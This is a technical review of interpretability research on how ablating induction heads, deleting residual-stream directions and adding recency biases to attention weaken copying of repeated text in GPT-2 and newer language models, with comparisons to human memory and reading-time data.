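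Suppose a head's output in one direction of the residual stream varies between 4 and 6, with an average of 5. The later layers have adapted to values near 5. Mean ablation changes the value by at most 1, while zero ablation changes it by at least 4, moving it far outside its normal range. Some of the damage from zero ablation therefore comes from the unfamiliar value rather than the missing information. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the same point, describing zero as an arbitrary value to the model.

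Resample ablation keeps the output realistic but can add false information. If the replacement comes from a text where "cats" is the word to copy, the induction head will raise the logit of "cats" after "washing". This could do more harm than using the head's average output, which favours no particular word. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes a fourth method, which starts from the average and adjusts this constant to minimise the model's loss. Any remaining damage is then unlikely to come from a badly chosen constant.

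Choosing between zero ablation and mean ablation sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads that Llama-3.1-8B relies on for school mathematics problems. Performance dropped by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. But *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), which studied how small models copy numbers into their answers, found a case where the method changed the conclusion. Zeroing one head in a Gemma model, L14H4, lowered accuracy by 19.4 percentage points, more than zeroing any other head. With mean ablation, the heads mattered as a group instead.

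### Measuring the loss of copying

Wang's test for the induction gain uses a token that marks the start of the text, a block of 128 random tokens and then the same block again. The gain, G, and the share of it that an ablation removes are:

G = (mean loss on the first copy) − (mean loss on the second copy)

share of gain removed = 1 − G(after ablation) / G(before ablation)

Averaged over 32 inputs, the intact GPT-2 small has a loss of 12.61 on the first copy and 0.21 on the second, so its gain is 12.40. (The first loss is above 10.8, the value for probability spread evenly over the vocabulary, because GPT-2 assigns higher probability to tokens that would be likely in ordinary text.) With the five strongest induction heads ablated, the losses are 12.51 and 7.65, and the gain falls by 60.8% to 4.86.

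The 60.8% fall in the gain is calculated from average losses, so it doesn't show what share of the tokens GPT-2 gets wrong. With an average loss of 7.65, the model could still be copying about 40% of the tokens almost perfectly and failing on the rest. It could also be giving every token a probability of about 1 in 2,100, which is far better than on the first copy but useless for prediction.

The gain could also shrink because the first copy became easier to predict, so both losses need checking. A rise in the loss on the first copy would be a sign of general damage, but the lack of a rise is only weak evidence against it, because even an undamaged model can barely predict random tokens before they repeat. Wang therefore also measured the loss on ordinary text from the Pile, a large public collection.

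### Removing heads from GPT-2 small

Wang used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over all texts and positions. The head then writes the same vector everywhere, so its output carries no information about tokens or positions. For comparison, Wang ablated five random sets of heads for each set of interest, matching the number of heads in each layer.

The group of 30 heads comes from Wang's map of the model's weights. It contains the five induction heads, the previous-token head L4H11 and 24 others.

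| Heads ablated | Gain removed | Random sets, median | Random sets, highest | Added loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.09 |
| L4H11 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.03 |
| The 24 others | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% | 0.21 |
| L4H11 and the 24 others | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 0.31 |
| All 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% | 0.51 |

Removing the five induction heads gives the clearest evidence that GPT-2 small depends on them to copy. None of the random sets removed more than 1.4% of the gain, and perplexity on ordinary text rose by only about 9%.

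The middle rows show that some heads can compensate when others are removed. Removing L4H11 alone eliminates 1.9% of the gain, removing the 24 other heads eliminates 13.5%, and removing all 25 eliminates 72.9%. The 24 probably include other previous-token heads. The 13.5% result is weak evidence, because removing one random set of 24 heads eliminated 36.1%.

The effects of the five induction heads and the other 25 heads also overlap, adding up to 133.7% of the gain when measured separately. Some overlap is expected, since removing the previous-token record also disables the induction heads.

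With all 30 heads ablated, the loss on the second copy is 11.76, close to the 12.41 on the first, so copying has almost stopped. But the ablation also adds 0.51 to the loss on ordinary text, which raises perplexity by about two-thirds. Some of this increase is probably due to lost copying, because names and phrases often repeat in ordinary text. The rest is general damage, and the 0.51 figure doesn't separate the two.

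### When removing one head gives misleading results

Removing any single induction head from GPT-2 damages copying less than removing certain other heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, zeroed each head of GPT-2 small in turn on inputs made up of four random common words, a full stop and the first three words again. The model had to predict the fourth word. Huang chose the five most damaging heads on half of the 200 examples and tested them on the other half.

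The five heads were L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3 and L11H0. On average, removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41, compared with 0.03 for random heads. L1H3 is one of the heads that Adler and colleagues found to carry information about position, with an induction score of zero.

Huang repeated the ablations on simple sums to check whether the damage was specific to copying. Removing the same heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by about 0.27, so most of the effect was not specific to copying. The difference between the two tasks was 0.14, and 0.06 in a larger run with 500 examples. Neither difference was clearly larger than removing random heads would produce.

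These results are compatible with Wang's. When one induction head is removed, the others can still copy the word. Many later components use the output of the first two layers, so zeroing a head there can disrupt much of the model. Huang used only zero ablation, which may have exaggerated the effect.

Huang also found a programming error in existing code that can invalidate this kind of experiment. In GPT-2, the output matrix combines the 12 heads' results into a single vector of 768 numbers. The code zeroed 64 of those numbers after this step, which removes part of every head's contribution instead of removing one head. The faulty code's estimates of the heads' importance had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057), and the two lists of the top five heads had no heads in common.

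The measured loss also depends on the metric. GPT-2's top choice for the fourth word was right 99.5% of the time, although it typically gave the right word a probability of only about 0.44. An ablation could lower this probability considerably without changing the top choice, so accuracy alone would not show the damage.

### Why five heads matter less in the larger models

Wang repeated the mean ablations in other models, using each model's five heads with the highest induction scores and a group of heads from its own map. Each random set in this table has as many heads as the whole group but includes none of its members.

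| Model | Total heads | Top five heads | Whole group | Heads in group | Random sets, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 30 | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 47 | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 184 | 23.9% |
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 25 | 6.9% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 443 | 2.9% |

In GPT-2 medium, ablating the top five heads raises the loss on the second copy from 0.20 to 0.62, so the typical probability of the right token falls from about 0.82 to 0.54. The model copies with much less certainty, although it has lost only 4.7% of the gain. In GPT-2 large, the typical probability falls from about 0.79 to 0.55.

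The small effect on the gain has three possible explanations. Five heads may be too few to remove, the remaining heads may already have been doing the same job, or they may have changed their behaviour to compensate.

Five heads are a much smaller share of the total in the larger models. If those models have dozens of induction heads, the top five may not be much more important than the next five. Ablating the top 10, 20 and 50 heads by induction score would test this, but Wang tested only the top five and the groups from the map. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the top five heads in Pythia 2.8B are an even smaller share of the total and still account for 41.3% of the gain.

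Redundancy can hide a loss even if no other head changes what it does. Suppose ten heads each add 3 to the logit of the right token, and all other tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary have a logit of 0. With all ten heads, the right token's logit is 30 and its probability is almost 1. Removing five heads lowers the logit to 15, but the probability is still 0.985. Removing two more lowers the logit to 9 and the probability to 0.14. Judged by probability, the first five heads seem to matter much less than the next two, even though all ten add the same amount to the logit.

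Wang describes the results for medium and large as extreme cases of compensation. But researchers can't tell from the losses alone whether any head changed its behaviour, and a short list of removed heads or redundancy among heads would explain the losses equally well. To detect compensation, they would have to compare the remaining heads' outputs before and after the removal.

Even a longer list of heads chosen by their attention patterns might miss some that copy. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) studied models trained with a penalty on the attention pattern that defines induction heads. At two strengths of the penalty, the pattern weakened but the models still learned to repeat random tokens. One of these models read the information from a neighbouring position instead. This shows that a model can copy without the usual pattern, but GPT-2 was trained without the penalty and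 may not do so.

The result for the whole group is convincing in GPT-2 medium, because the loss on the first copy hardly changes and removing random sets of heads reduces the gain by only 2.0%. In GPT-2 large, the group is a quarter of all the heads. Removing it adds 4.8 to the loss on ordinary text and raises the loss on the first copy from 12.56 to 14.73. This damages so much of the model that the 108.5% is weak evidence about copying in particular.

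Wang also tested GPT-Neo-125M, a similar model from a different developer. Ablating its top five heads removed 63.7% of the gain, but ablating 32 random heads outside its group removed almost exactly as much. Given that comparison, the whole-group result of 101.3% is not strong evidence that the group is important.

### Removing directions and neurons

Wang also tried to stop copying without removing any heads. This experiment deletes two of the 768 directions in GPT-2 small's residual stream. If the columns of V are the two directions, each at right angles to the other and of length 1, the deletion replaces the stream x with:

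x − VVᵀx

Wang applied this before every layer and before the final conversion to logits, so no component could use either direction to pass information to a later layer. Wang used the weights to choose the directions, starting with the ten that the model's heads use most widely and selecting the two most closely tied to position relative to their connection with the tokens themselves. Wang reasoned that induction depends on the order of tokens.

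The table compares this pair with other pairs. The losses for the intact model differ slightly from those above because Wang drew new random tokens.

| Directions deleted | Gain removed | Loss on first copy | Loss on second copy | Added loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.56 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wang's pair | 92.3% | 12.84 | 11.89 | 1.6 |
| Two directions in which the stream varies most | 87.4% | 18.40 | 16.84 | 7.0 |
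| Two coordinates with the largest values | 57.5% | 18.44 | 13.20 | 4.2 |
| Two main directions of the position embeddings | 31.3% | 12.60 | 4.14 | 0.4 |
| Two random directions | 0.2% | 12.58 | 0.27 | 0.1 |

Deleting Wang's pair of directions stops copying, since the loss on the second copy rises nearly to the level of the first. But it also increases perplexity on ordinary text about fivefold. Ablating the 30 heads removes slightly more of the gain from repetition and adds only a third as much loss on ordinary text. Other parts of GPT-2 also use the information in the two directions, so deleting them does not remove copying selectively.

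The next two rows show why the gain needs checking against other measures. Deleting the two directions in which the stream varies most removes 87.4% of the gain, but it also raises the loss on the first copy by almost 6, so the model has become much worse at predicting text in general, including copying. Deleting the position embeddings' own main directions has a smaller and more selective effect, so the result for Wang's pair is not simply due to removing the strongest position signal.

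Deleting the corresponding pair of directions removed 82.5% of the gain in GPT-2 medium and 81.8% in large, but worsened results on ordinary text by 3.4 and 1.3. In these larger models, this had a much bigger effect than removing five heads, probably because deleting a direction affects every head that uses it, including any outside those five.

Ablating neurons has a weaker effect. In GPT-2 small, ablating the 1,000 MLP neurons most strongly coupled to the five induction heads removed 19.5% of the gain. It also added 0.11 to the loss on ordinary text, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. Ablating the top 300 neurons removed 3.4% of the gain, and ablating one random set of 300 removed 2.0%, so the contribution is spread over many neurons. Four of the five induction heads are also among the three heads in their layer with the weakest input from neurons.

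The five induction heads are the most selective target that Wang tested in GPT-2 small. Removing them eliminates three times as much of the gain as removing the 1,000 neurons, and harms the model's performance on ordinary text slightly less.

### Single heads in small models

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations, removing one head at a time from models with one to six layers. They measured the effect on ordinary text with an in-context learning score, the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. The score is more negative when a model benefits more from a longer text. In small models without MLPs, nearly all of this benefit appeared to come from induction heads.

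The score covers every way earlier text helps prediction, so it can't be converted into the share of copying lost. Damage that raises both losses equally cancels out, so general damage is less likely to be mistaken for a loss of in-context learning. But removing most of the other heads seemed to improve in-context learning. The researchers suggested that a model with worse ordinary predictions has more to gain from the earlier text. Wang's random tokens largely avoid this problem because they leave almost no ordinary predictions to damage.

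In their version of zero ablation, Olsson and colleagues set one head's output to zero but kept all the attention patterns saved from an earlier run of the intact model. This isolates what the head contributes to the content that later heads carry. But it misses most of a previous-token head's contribution to induction, because that head works by changing where the induction heads attend.

The results were less clear in small models with MLPs. Removing a head can shift the input to an MLP and disrupt its neurons, even if the head did nothing useful for the task. An MLP that normally uses two heads may also work well enough with one. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one of the induction heads moved the score in the opposite direction from removing the others. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their larger models, which go up to 13 billion parameters, because of the cost.

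### Blocking the route instead of the heads

It is also possible to remove induction without choosing a list of heads. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, did this in a model with the design of GPT-2 XL by blocking the route that induction uses in every head at once. It took two runs:

1. In the first run, they stopped every head from carrying information from a token in the original string to the token right after it. They saved the keys that resulted, which lacked the record of the previous token.
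2. In the second run, they used these keys whenever a token in the copy attended to the token that had followed it in the original.

The model had to copy strings of different letters, either forwards or backwards. To copy backwards, it must output the token that came before the current token's earlier occurrence. The researchers call the heads needed for this anti-induction heads. These heads attend to the earlier occurrence and read the record of the token before it.

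In the model fine-tuned for forward copying, blocking the induction route reduced accuracy to zero, while blocking the anti-induction route had no effect. The results were reversed in the model fine-tuned for backward copying. The pretrained model showed the same contrast, but less strongly. This is strong evidence that the damage is specific, because a generally broken model would fail at both tasks. The strings were only 3 to 10 letters long, though, and the researchers did not report the effect on ordinary text.

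The result also supports K-composition, because the intervention removes the previous-token record from the keys but leaves the queries unchanged. If the model could also copy through Q-composition, it should still have done so.

Veitsman and colleagues link to a reproduction of GPT-2 XL by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, not OpenAI's original. The reproduction has the same design but different weights, so its individual heads may not match the original's.

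### Recalling a list in order

In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) removed induction heads from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, drawn from four families newer than GPT-2. In their first test, a model read 500 common words in random order, then one word from the middle of the list again. The researchers measured the probability the model gave to the word that had followed it in the list, averaged over 5,000 orderings.

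In the base version of Gemma-2-9B, this probability was 0.071. It fell to 0.053 with the top 20 induction heads removed and to 0.002, the same as an even guess among the 500 words, with the top 30 removed. Removing 30 random heads lowered it to 0.022, so some of the drop was general damage. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, removing 100 induction heads lowered the probability from about 0.04 to 0.014, while removing 100 random heads raised it to 0.069. The researchers suggested that some of the other heads normally reduce copying.

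Even with no heads removed, Llama-3.1-8B gave the next word a probability of about 0.001, so removing heads could hardly reduce its recall on this test. The test may be too hard because only one word repeats, so a head like GPT-2's L5H1, which needs at least two matching tokens, would contribute little.

The second test was closer to copying a whole passage. The prompt contained ten lists of 14 letters. An exact copy followed each of the first nine lists, and the model had to copy the tenth. The table shows how likely the model was to follow one letter with the next letter on the list.

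| Model | Intact | 50 induction heads removed | 50 random heads removed | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

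The results of removing 50 induction heads from the instruction-tuned models are good evidence of an effect specific to those heads, because removing 50 random heads did little harm. Removing 100 random heads severely damaged most of the models, so the low scores after removing 100 induction heads no longer show a specific effect. The results for the base Llama model are less clear even with fewer heads removed. Its recall fell to 0.46 after removing 25 random heads, slightly lower than the 0.54 after removing 25 induction heads. Results also varied widely among the 50 prompts.

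Bajaj and colleagues used zero ablation for these figures. On the 500-word test, they also tried a form of mean ablation in which a head spreads its attention evenly over the text instead of writing its average output. This had a similar but smaller effect.

Their ranking of heads may also have been less selective than Wang's. Their induction scores for the base version of Mistral-7B average 0.54 with a standard deviation of only 0.06, and they note that most heads in a model had similar scores. In GPT-2 small, a few heads score above 0.9 and many score near zero, so it is much easier to tell which heads to remove.

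## How does a recency bias weaken copying in GPT-2?

A recency bias raises an attention head's scores for nearby tokens, which leaves less attention for the distant token that an induction head would copy. Vaidya and colleagues added such a bias to one layer of GPT-2 at a time and fitted its strength to people's answers. GPT-2 then copied repeated passages less accurately, and its word-by-word accuracy became more like people's. But the bias reduces attention to all distant tokens, not just the ones an induction head would copy, and in layer 5 it raised perplexity on ordinary text by more than 40%.

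### The formula

The bias is a number added to each attention score before the softmax. For a token d positions back, head h adds:

bias(h, d) = α(h) × d^(−exp(β(h)))

Here α sets the strength of the bias and exp(β) sets how quickly it fades with distance. The exponential keeps the exponent positive, so the bias always shrinks as d grows. A positive α favours nearby tokens, and a negative α favours distant ones. Each head has its own α and β, so a layer of 12 heads has 24 learned numbers. GPT-2's own weights don't change.

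Vaidya and colleagues chose this shape because human recall tends to fade as a power of time. The formula depends only on distance, so a bias fitted to one passage also works on passages of other lengths.

The printed formula divides by zero at distance 0, which is the current token. An infinite score would break the softmax, so the program must use some other value there. In the notes to their released code, Vaidya and colleagues mention the bias but not the value used for the current token. The current token appears to receive a large boost, because after fitting, layer 5 attended more to it and less to everything else, including the five most recent tokens. Counting distance from 1 would have this effect, since the current token would get the full α and the previous token less. The calculations below assume that distance is counted this way.

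### A worked example

Suppose an induction head at the second "washing" can attend to only two positions. The first "dogs", 64 positions back, has a score of 4, and the current token has a score of 2. Without a recency bias, "dogs" gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + e²), or 88% of the attention.

We now add the bias with an exponent of 1. Distance starts at 1 for the current token, and "dogs" is at distance 65.

| α | Added to "dogs" | Added to the current token | Attention to "dogs" |
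|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 88% |
| 0.373 | 0.006 | 0.373 | 84% |
| 3 | 0.046 | 3 | 28% |

Vaidya and colleagues plot an example bias with an α of 0.373 and an exponent of almost exactly 1. It has little effect on this head, but an α of 3 cuts the attention to "dogs" by about two-thirds, almost entirely by raising the competing score.

The example also shows how a biased model could improve gradually over several showings, as people do. At the third "washing", the head can attend to two copies of "dogs", 64 and 129 positions back. If both have a score of 4 and α is 3, they get 43% of the attention between them, compared with 28% for the single copy at the second showing. Without the bias, the share would already be 88% at the second showing and would rise only to 94% at the third.

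### Fitting the bias to people's answers

The fitting procedure adjusts α and β to make the model's accuracy on each word match people's. It minimises this error:

error = (1/W) × Σ N(i) × (P_human(i) − P_model(i))²

W is the number of words people had to predict, and N(i) is the number of people who answered for word i. P_human(i) is the share of them who were right, and P_model(i) is the model's accuracy on the same word. Suppose 50 people answered for a word and 40% were right. If P_model is 0.99, the word adds 17.4 to the sum. Lowering P_model to 0.6 reduces this to 2.

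Vaidya and colleagues define both quantities as accuracy, but a model's top choice for a single word is either right or wrong. They did the fitting with gradient descent, which needs a quantity that changes smoothly, so P_model was presumably the probability of the right word at that stage.

For each layer, the researchers fitted the bias to one passage at a time, from five random starting points. Each fit ran for 2,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.005. They drew the starting values of α and β from a standard normal distribution, so about half the heads began with a bias towards distant tokens.

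They tested the fitted biases in two ways:

- **New words in the same passage.** They left 30% of the prompts out of the fitting. The error fell by an average of 52.9% on the prompts used for fitting and 40.4% on the others. Most of the improvement on the held-out prompts came in the first 1,000 steps.
- **New passages.** They applied the bias to the four passages it had not been fitted to. Accuracy on later showings moved towards people's accuracy, while predictions on the first showing hardly changed.

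These tests are good evidence that the bias captures more than the quirks of individual words. But the error is calculated from squared differences, so a 40.4% fall in the error means the typical difference between GPT-2 and people shrank by only about 23%. All five passages also came from the same collection of spoken stories.

### Results by layer

Vaidya and colleagues started with layer 5, where the induction pattern first becomes prominent, then repeated the procedure in each of the other layers. The table gives the changes after fitting, with layer numbers in brackets.

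| Biased layer | Correlation with people, later showings | Correlation with people, first showing | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (6) | up about 0.2 | down about 0.03 | up more than 40% |
| 8 (9) | largest increase | modest decrease | up about 15% |
| Earliest and latest layers | small increase | not given separately | up about 10% |

They measured perplexity on non-repeating stories that the model had not seen in fine-tuning. They recommended applying the bias at layer 8, which gave the largest gain in correlation for a fairly small increase in perplexity. That choice needs a test on new passages, because picking the best of 12 layers after seeing the results tends to exaggerate that layer's advantage.

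A 40% increase in perplexity adds about 0.34 to the loss. When Wang removed GPT-2 small's five strongest induction heads, the loss on ordinary text rose by only 0.09. The two experiments used different texts and slightly different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the damage from the layer 5 bias is unrelated to induction.

Vaidya and colleagues interpreted the higher perplexity as a sign that GPT-2's general skill at prediction depends partly on its superhuman recall. This is probably part of the explanation, but the bias also changes the other heads in layer 5. Many of GPT-2's heads attend mostly to the first token when they are inactive, and the bias reduces this attention. For example, if an inactive head at position 120 gives the first token a score of 4 and the current token a score of 2, an α of 3 cuts its attention to the first token from 88% to 27%.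 The head then adds information about the current token when it would normally add very little.

The higher correlation on later showings is also hard to interpret. It was bound to be low while GPT-2 predicted the repeated text almost perfectly, and it can rise once the model makes mistakes. GPT-2's predictions already resemble people's when it isn't copying. Any damage that made it copy less and rely more on those predictions could therefore make it look more human, even if its memory had not become more like ours.

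### Why did biasing any layer help?

The recency bias improved the correlation on later showings in every layer, with the strongest effect in layers 3 to 8 (numbered 4 to 9 in the paper). The researchers had expected it to work only in layers 5 to 11, where they had found the induction pattern.

They offered two possible explanations. GPT-2 may rely on more than its induction heads to recall a repeated passage, or a bias in another layer may change the input to those heads.

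The second explanation fits layers 3 and 4 well, since they contain L3H3 and L4H11, which record the previous token. With an α of 3 and an exponent of 1, the bias adds 3 to the current token's attention score and 1.5 to the previous token's, so the odds for the previous token fall by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5. If a head gave the previous token 100 times as much attention as the current one, it would still give it 96% after the bias. L4H11 has roughly that ratio between the previous token and its next choice. If the ratio were 2 to 1, which is closer to L3H3, the previous token's share would drop from 67% to 31%. L4H11 depends on several such imprecise heads in earlier layers, so disrupting them could weaken copying even if L4H11 itself has no bias.

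Changed inputs can't explain the result for layer 8 as easily, because the five strongest induction heads are all in earlier layers. A bias in layer 8 can't affect their inputs or outputs, but it could weaken copying by later heads, or by heads in layer 8 with a less clear induction pattern. It could also disrupt heads that pass on information about repetition, such as L8H6 and L8H10. Or it could make the model's predictions worse in a way that happens to match people's mistakes.

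The layers are also hard to compare because each one has its own fitted bias. The bias may be strong in layer 5 and weak in layer 11, for example. The results show how closely GPT-2 can match people when a given layer is changed, but not how much each layer contributes to copying.

### Does the bias target induction or all distant attention?

The bias on a token depends only on its distance, so the right word to copy gets the same bias as any other word at that distance. Suppose the induction head in the worked example can also attend to an irrelevant word 63 positions back, with a score of 2. Without a bias, "dogs" gets 79% of the attention, and the irrelevant word and the current token get 11% each. With an α of 3, "dogs" gets 27%, the irrelevant word 4% and the current token 70%. Both distant words lose about two-thirds of their attention, and "dogs" still gets more than 7 times as much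 as the irrelevant word.

The bias therefore weakens the copying signal without directing it to the wrong earlier word. It may also add a misleading signal, because a head that copies whatever it attends to would now tend to raise the logit of "washing" right after "washing". Later layers may correct this, but it is another difference between a biased head and one that is merely worse at retrieving earlier words.

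After the bias was fitted in layer 5, attention to the token that induction would copy fell. The shares of attention to the first token, the five most recent tokens, earlier copies of the current token and all other tokens also fell, so the effect in layer 5 was not specific to induction.

Several controls would help to separate induction from the bias's other effects:

- **Bias only the induction heads.** In layer 5, this would mean fitting L5H1 and L5H5 alone, then comparing the result with a bias in the other ten heads.
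- **Lower only the score of the token to copy.** If this made GPT-2 resemble people just as well, the loss of other distant attention would not be needed to explain the result.
- **Match the damage.** Another change that raises perplexity by 40%, such as adding noise to the layer's output, would show how much the correlation rises when a model simply gets worse.
- **Use the same bias in every layer.** This would separate the importance of a layer from the strength of the bias fitted to it.

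Vaidya and colleagues report none of these controls. They also didn't measure the induction gain on random tokens, so their results can't be compared with Wang's ablations as a share of copying lost. The experiment shows that a recency bias can weaken copying and make GPT-2's performance on repeated text more like people's, but weaker induction may not be the whole reason for that change.

### Does the bias describe human forgetting?

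The power law applies to the attention scores, but the softmax then turns each score into an exponential. The bias therefore multiplies a token's weight, before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, by:

exp(α × d^(−exp(β)))

With an α of 3 and an exponent of 1, this factor is 20.1 for the current token, 4.5 for the previous one, 1.35 at a distance of 10 and 1.05 at a distance of 65. Beyond that it stays close to 1, so the bias favors a word from the last minute barely more than one from much earlier. For attention itself to follow a power law, the bias would have to be −c × log d, which multiplies each weight by d^(−c).

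This problem could not have shown up in the human data, because the nearest copy of a repeated word was always 51 to 106 words back. Fitting the bias to such a narrow range gives little evidence of how memory fades over shorter or longer distances. Vaidya and colleagues describe the biased model as an explicit model of human memory, but their data mainly constrain how much GPT-2 should rely on the distant text as a whole.

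Recency in the model also depends on the number of tokens rather than time, so the pauses in the human experiment have no effect on it. People often remember the first items in a list unusually well, which a bias based only on recency can't reproduce.

### Other recency biases

Other researchers have tested whether recency biases help a language model predict how long people spend reading each word. Their participants read each text once, so these studies can test a bias as a general model of human memory, but they can't test whether it weakens copying.

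The closest parallel to the work on repeated passages is by de Varda and Marelli (2024), in *Locally Biased Transformers Better Align with Human Reading Times*. They also changed the attention scores of the finished GPT-2 small, but used one setting for the whole model:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × exp(−λ × d)

They chose α = 0.37 and λ = 82.86 by fitting reading times from one dataset. Because λ is so large, the second term is 0.37 for the current token and about 10⁻³⁷ for the previous one. In effect, the formula adds a small boost to the current token alone and shrinks the differences between all the other scores by 37%, rather than creating a gradual decay.

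The change improved reading-time predictions in three of six datasets, including the one used to choose the settings. It made almost no difference in two and worsened predictions in one. It also raised the average surprisal in all six, so GPT-2 became worse at predicting text. The new surprisal values correlated more strongly with word frequency, as expected if the model were using context less.

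ALiBi (attention with linear biases) subtracts m × d from every attention score, where d is the distance between the two tokens and the slope m differs between heads. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) introduced the method to handle long inputs, not to model human memory. It reports that lengthening the input from 1,024 to 1,724 tokens raised the perplexity of a model with sinusoidal position embeddings from 19.34 to 38.24. With ALiBi, perplexity fell slightly, from 18.66 to 18.15.

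The next table applies each bias to the two-token example, with the word to copy either 64 or 500 positions back. The four ALiBi slopes are those of a model with four heads per layer.

| Bias | Attention to a word 64 back | Attention to a word 500 back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 88% |
| Vaidya and colleagues, α = 3 | 28% | 27% |
| de Varda and Marelli | 71% | 71% |
| ALiBi, slope 1/256 | 85% | 51% |
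| ALiBi, slope 1/64 | 73% | 0.3% |
| ALiBi, slope 1/16 | 12% | almost 0% |
| ALiBi, slope 1/4 | almost 0% | almost 0% |

Only ALiBi makes copying much harder as the distance grows. But attention falls off with distance much faster in some of its heads than in others, and a head with a slope of 1/256 could still copy well from 64 tokens back. A model trained with ALiBi could learn to form its induction heads where the slopes are small.

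### Adding a bias during training

Adding a recency bias to a finished model disturbs heads that were trained without it. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024) measured the size of this effect in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, using small models with two layers of four heads each, trained on about 2 billion tokens. The figures below show how much each model's surprisal improved the prediction of reading times, added up over six datasets. Higher is better.

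| Bias | Added after training | Used in training as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,149 | does not apply |
| de Varda and Marelli | 2,131 | 2,115 |
| ALiBi, four slopes | 2,088 | 2,553 |
| ALiBi, best single slope | 2,141 | 2,288 |

Adding either bias to a finished model made its predictions slightly worse. ALiBi clearly helped when the model was also trained with it, especially with a mixture of slopes. Clark and colleagues found that heads with steep slopes attended most to a verb's subject and object, which are usually nearby, while a gentler slope was more useful for linking a pronoun to an earlier noun. This suggests that a single slope may not suit every kind of information.

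The model trained with four slopes also had a lower perplexity than the model with no bias. So a recency bias doesn't have to make a language model worse, and much of the harm in GPT-2 may come from adding the bias after training. But the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the models trained with a bias also lacked the position embeddings that the unbiased model used.

Training with a bias doesn't always improve the prediction of reading times. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, trained small models with GPT-2's design on 10 million or 100 million words of text suited to children. They multiplied the attention weights by a retention factor after the softmax, so attention lost by a distant word did not pass to a nearer one:

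retention(d) = 1 if d < E, and otherwise 1 − ((d − E + 1) / (n − E))^(1/(eα))

Here n is the length of the input window, *e* is Euler's number and E is the size of a buffer in which memory is perfect. With a window of 1,024 tokens, a buffer of 10 and an α of 2, retention would be about 0.41 at 64 tokens back and 0.12 at 500. Unlike the bias fitted to GPT-2, this one continues to weaken the influence of older text.

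Without the buffer, the decay made the models slightly worse at predicting text. Their output contained many spelling errors, a sign that they weren't retaining the pieces of a word. With a buffer of 5 or 10 tokens, they predicted text slightly better than models with perfect memory. In the models trained on 100 million words, accuracy on a grammar test rose by 2.3 percentage points. But the same models predicted reading times less well, both in eye-tracking data and in an experiment where people pressed a key to see each word.

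The effect of the buffer suggests a further test for GPT-2. The bias that Vaidya and colleagues fitted changes most steeply over the last few tokens, where Thamma and Heilbron found that forgetting does the most harm. Giving the last ten tokens the same bias would leave their scores unchanged relative to one another, while still reducing attention to a word 64 positions back. If perplexity then rose by much less than 40%, most of the original increase would have come from disturbing local attention.

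### Forgetting that depends on content

Oh and Linzen criticise existing methods because they make a word's decay depend only on its age or on how common it is. They suggest that models could instead forget whole phrases together, or have a limited ability to retrieve several similar items. People often confuse similar words, names or phrases, which a bias based on distance alone can't explain.

Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, compared two biases based on distance with two that depend on the words in between. One of the latter is a forgetting gate. Each word k has a learned value f(k) between 0 and 1, and the score for an earlier word changes by:

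Σ log f(k), summing over every word after it, up to and including the current one

If every f is 0.99, the score of a word 64 positions back falls by 0.64. If one word in between has an f of 0.1, it falls by about 2.9. A change of topic could therefore lower the scores of earlier words much more than the same number of ordinary words would.

The other method, stick-breaking attention, starts with the nearest word and works backward, giving each word a share of the attention that is left. If two copies of "dogs" would each take 90% of what is available, the nearer copy gets 90% and the older one gets 9%. A recent match therefore largely blocks an older one, even if they are close together.

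The researchers trained two-layer and four-layer models on three collections of text and tested them on six sets of reading times. No method was significantly better than ordinary attention. ALiBi scored higher in only two of the six combinations of model size and training text, so the clear gain Clark and colleagues found may depend on the details of training. Limiting each layer to the last two, three or five tokens was significantly worse in every case.

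One of the two content-based methods scored highest in five of the six combinations, and the forgetting gate scored higher than ALiBi in all six. These differences were not significant either, but they were in the direction that Oh and Linzen suggested. Bu and colleagues concluded that theories of forgetting should take more account of the material between a word and the moment a reader needs it.

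## What other methods weaken copying, and what do they cost?

Besides adding a recency bias or removing whole heads, researchers have weakened copying by blocking the induction pattern, scaling down induction heads, switching off neurons that respond to repetition, and changing how a model trains. Most of these methods also make the model worse at learning from examples in its prompt. Switching off neurons in the middle layers has the smallest side effects, but researchers did not test whether the model could still copy a repeated passage. Most of the experiments used models newer than GPT-2.

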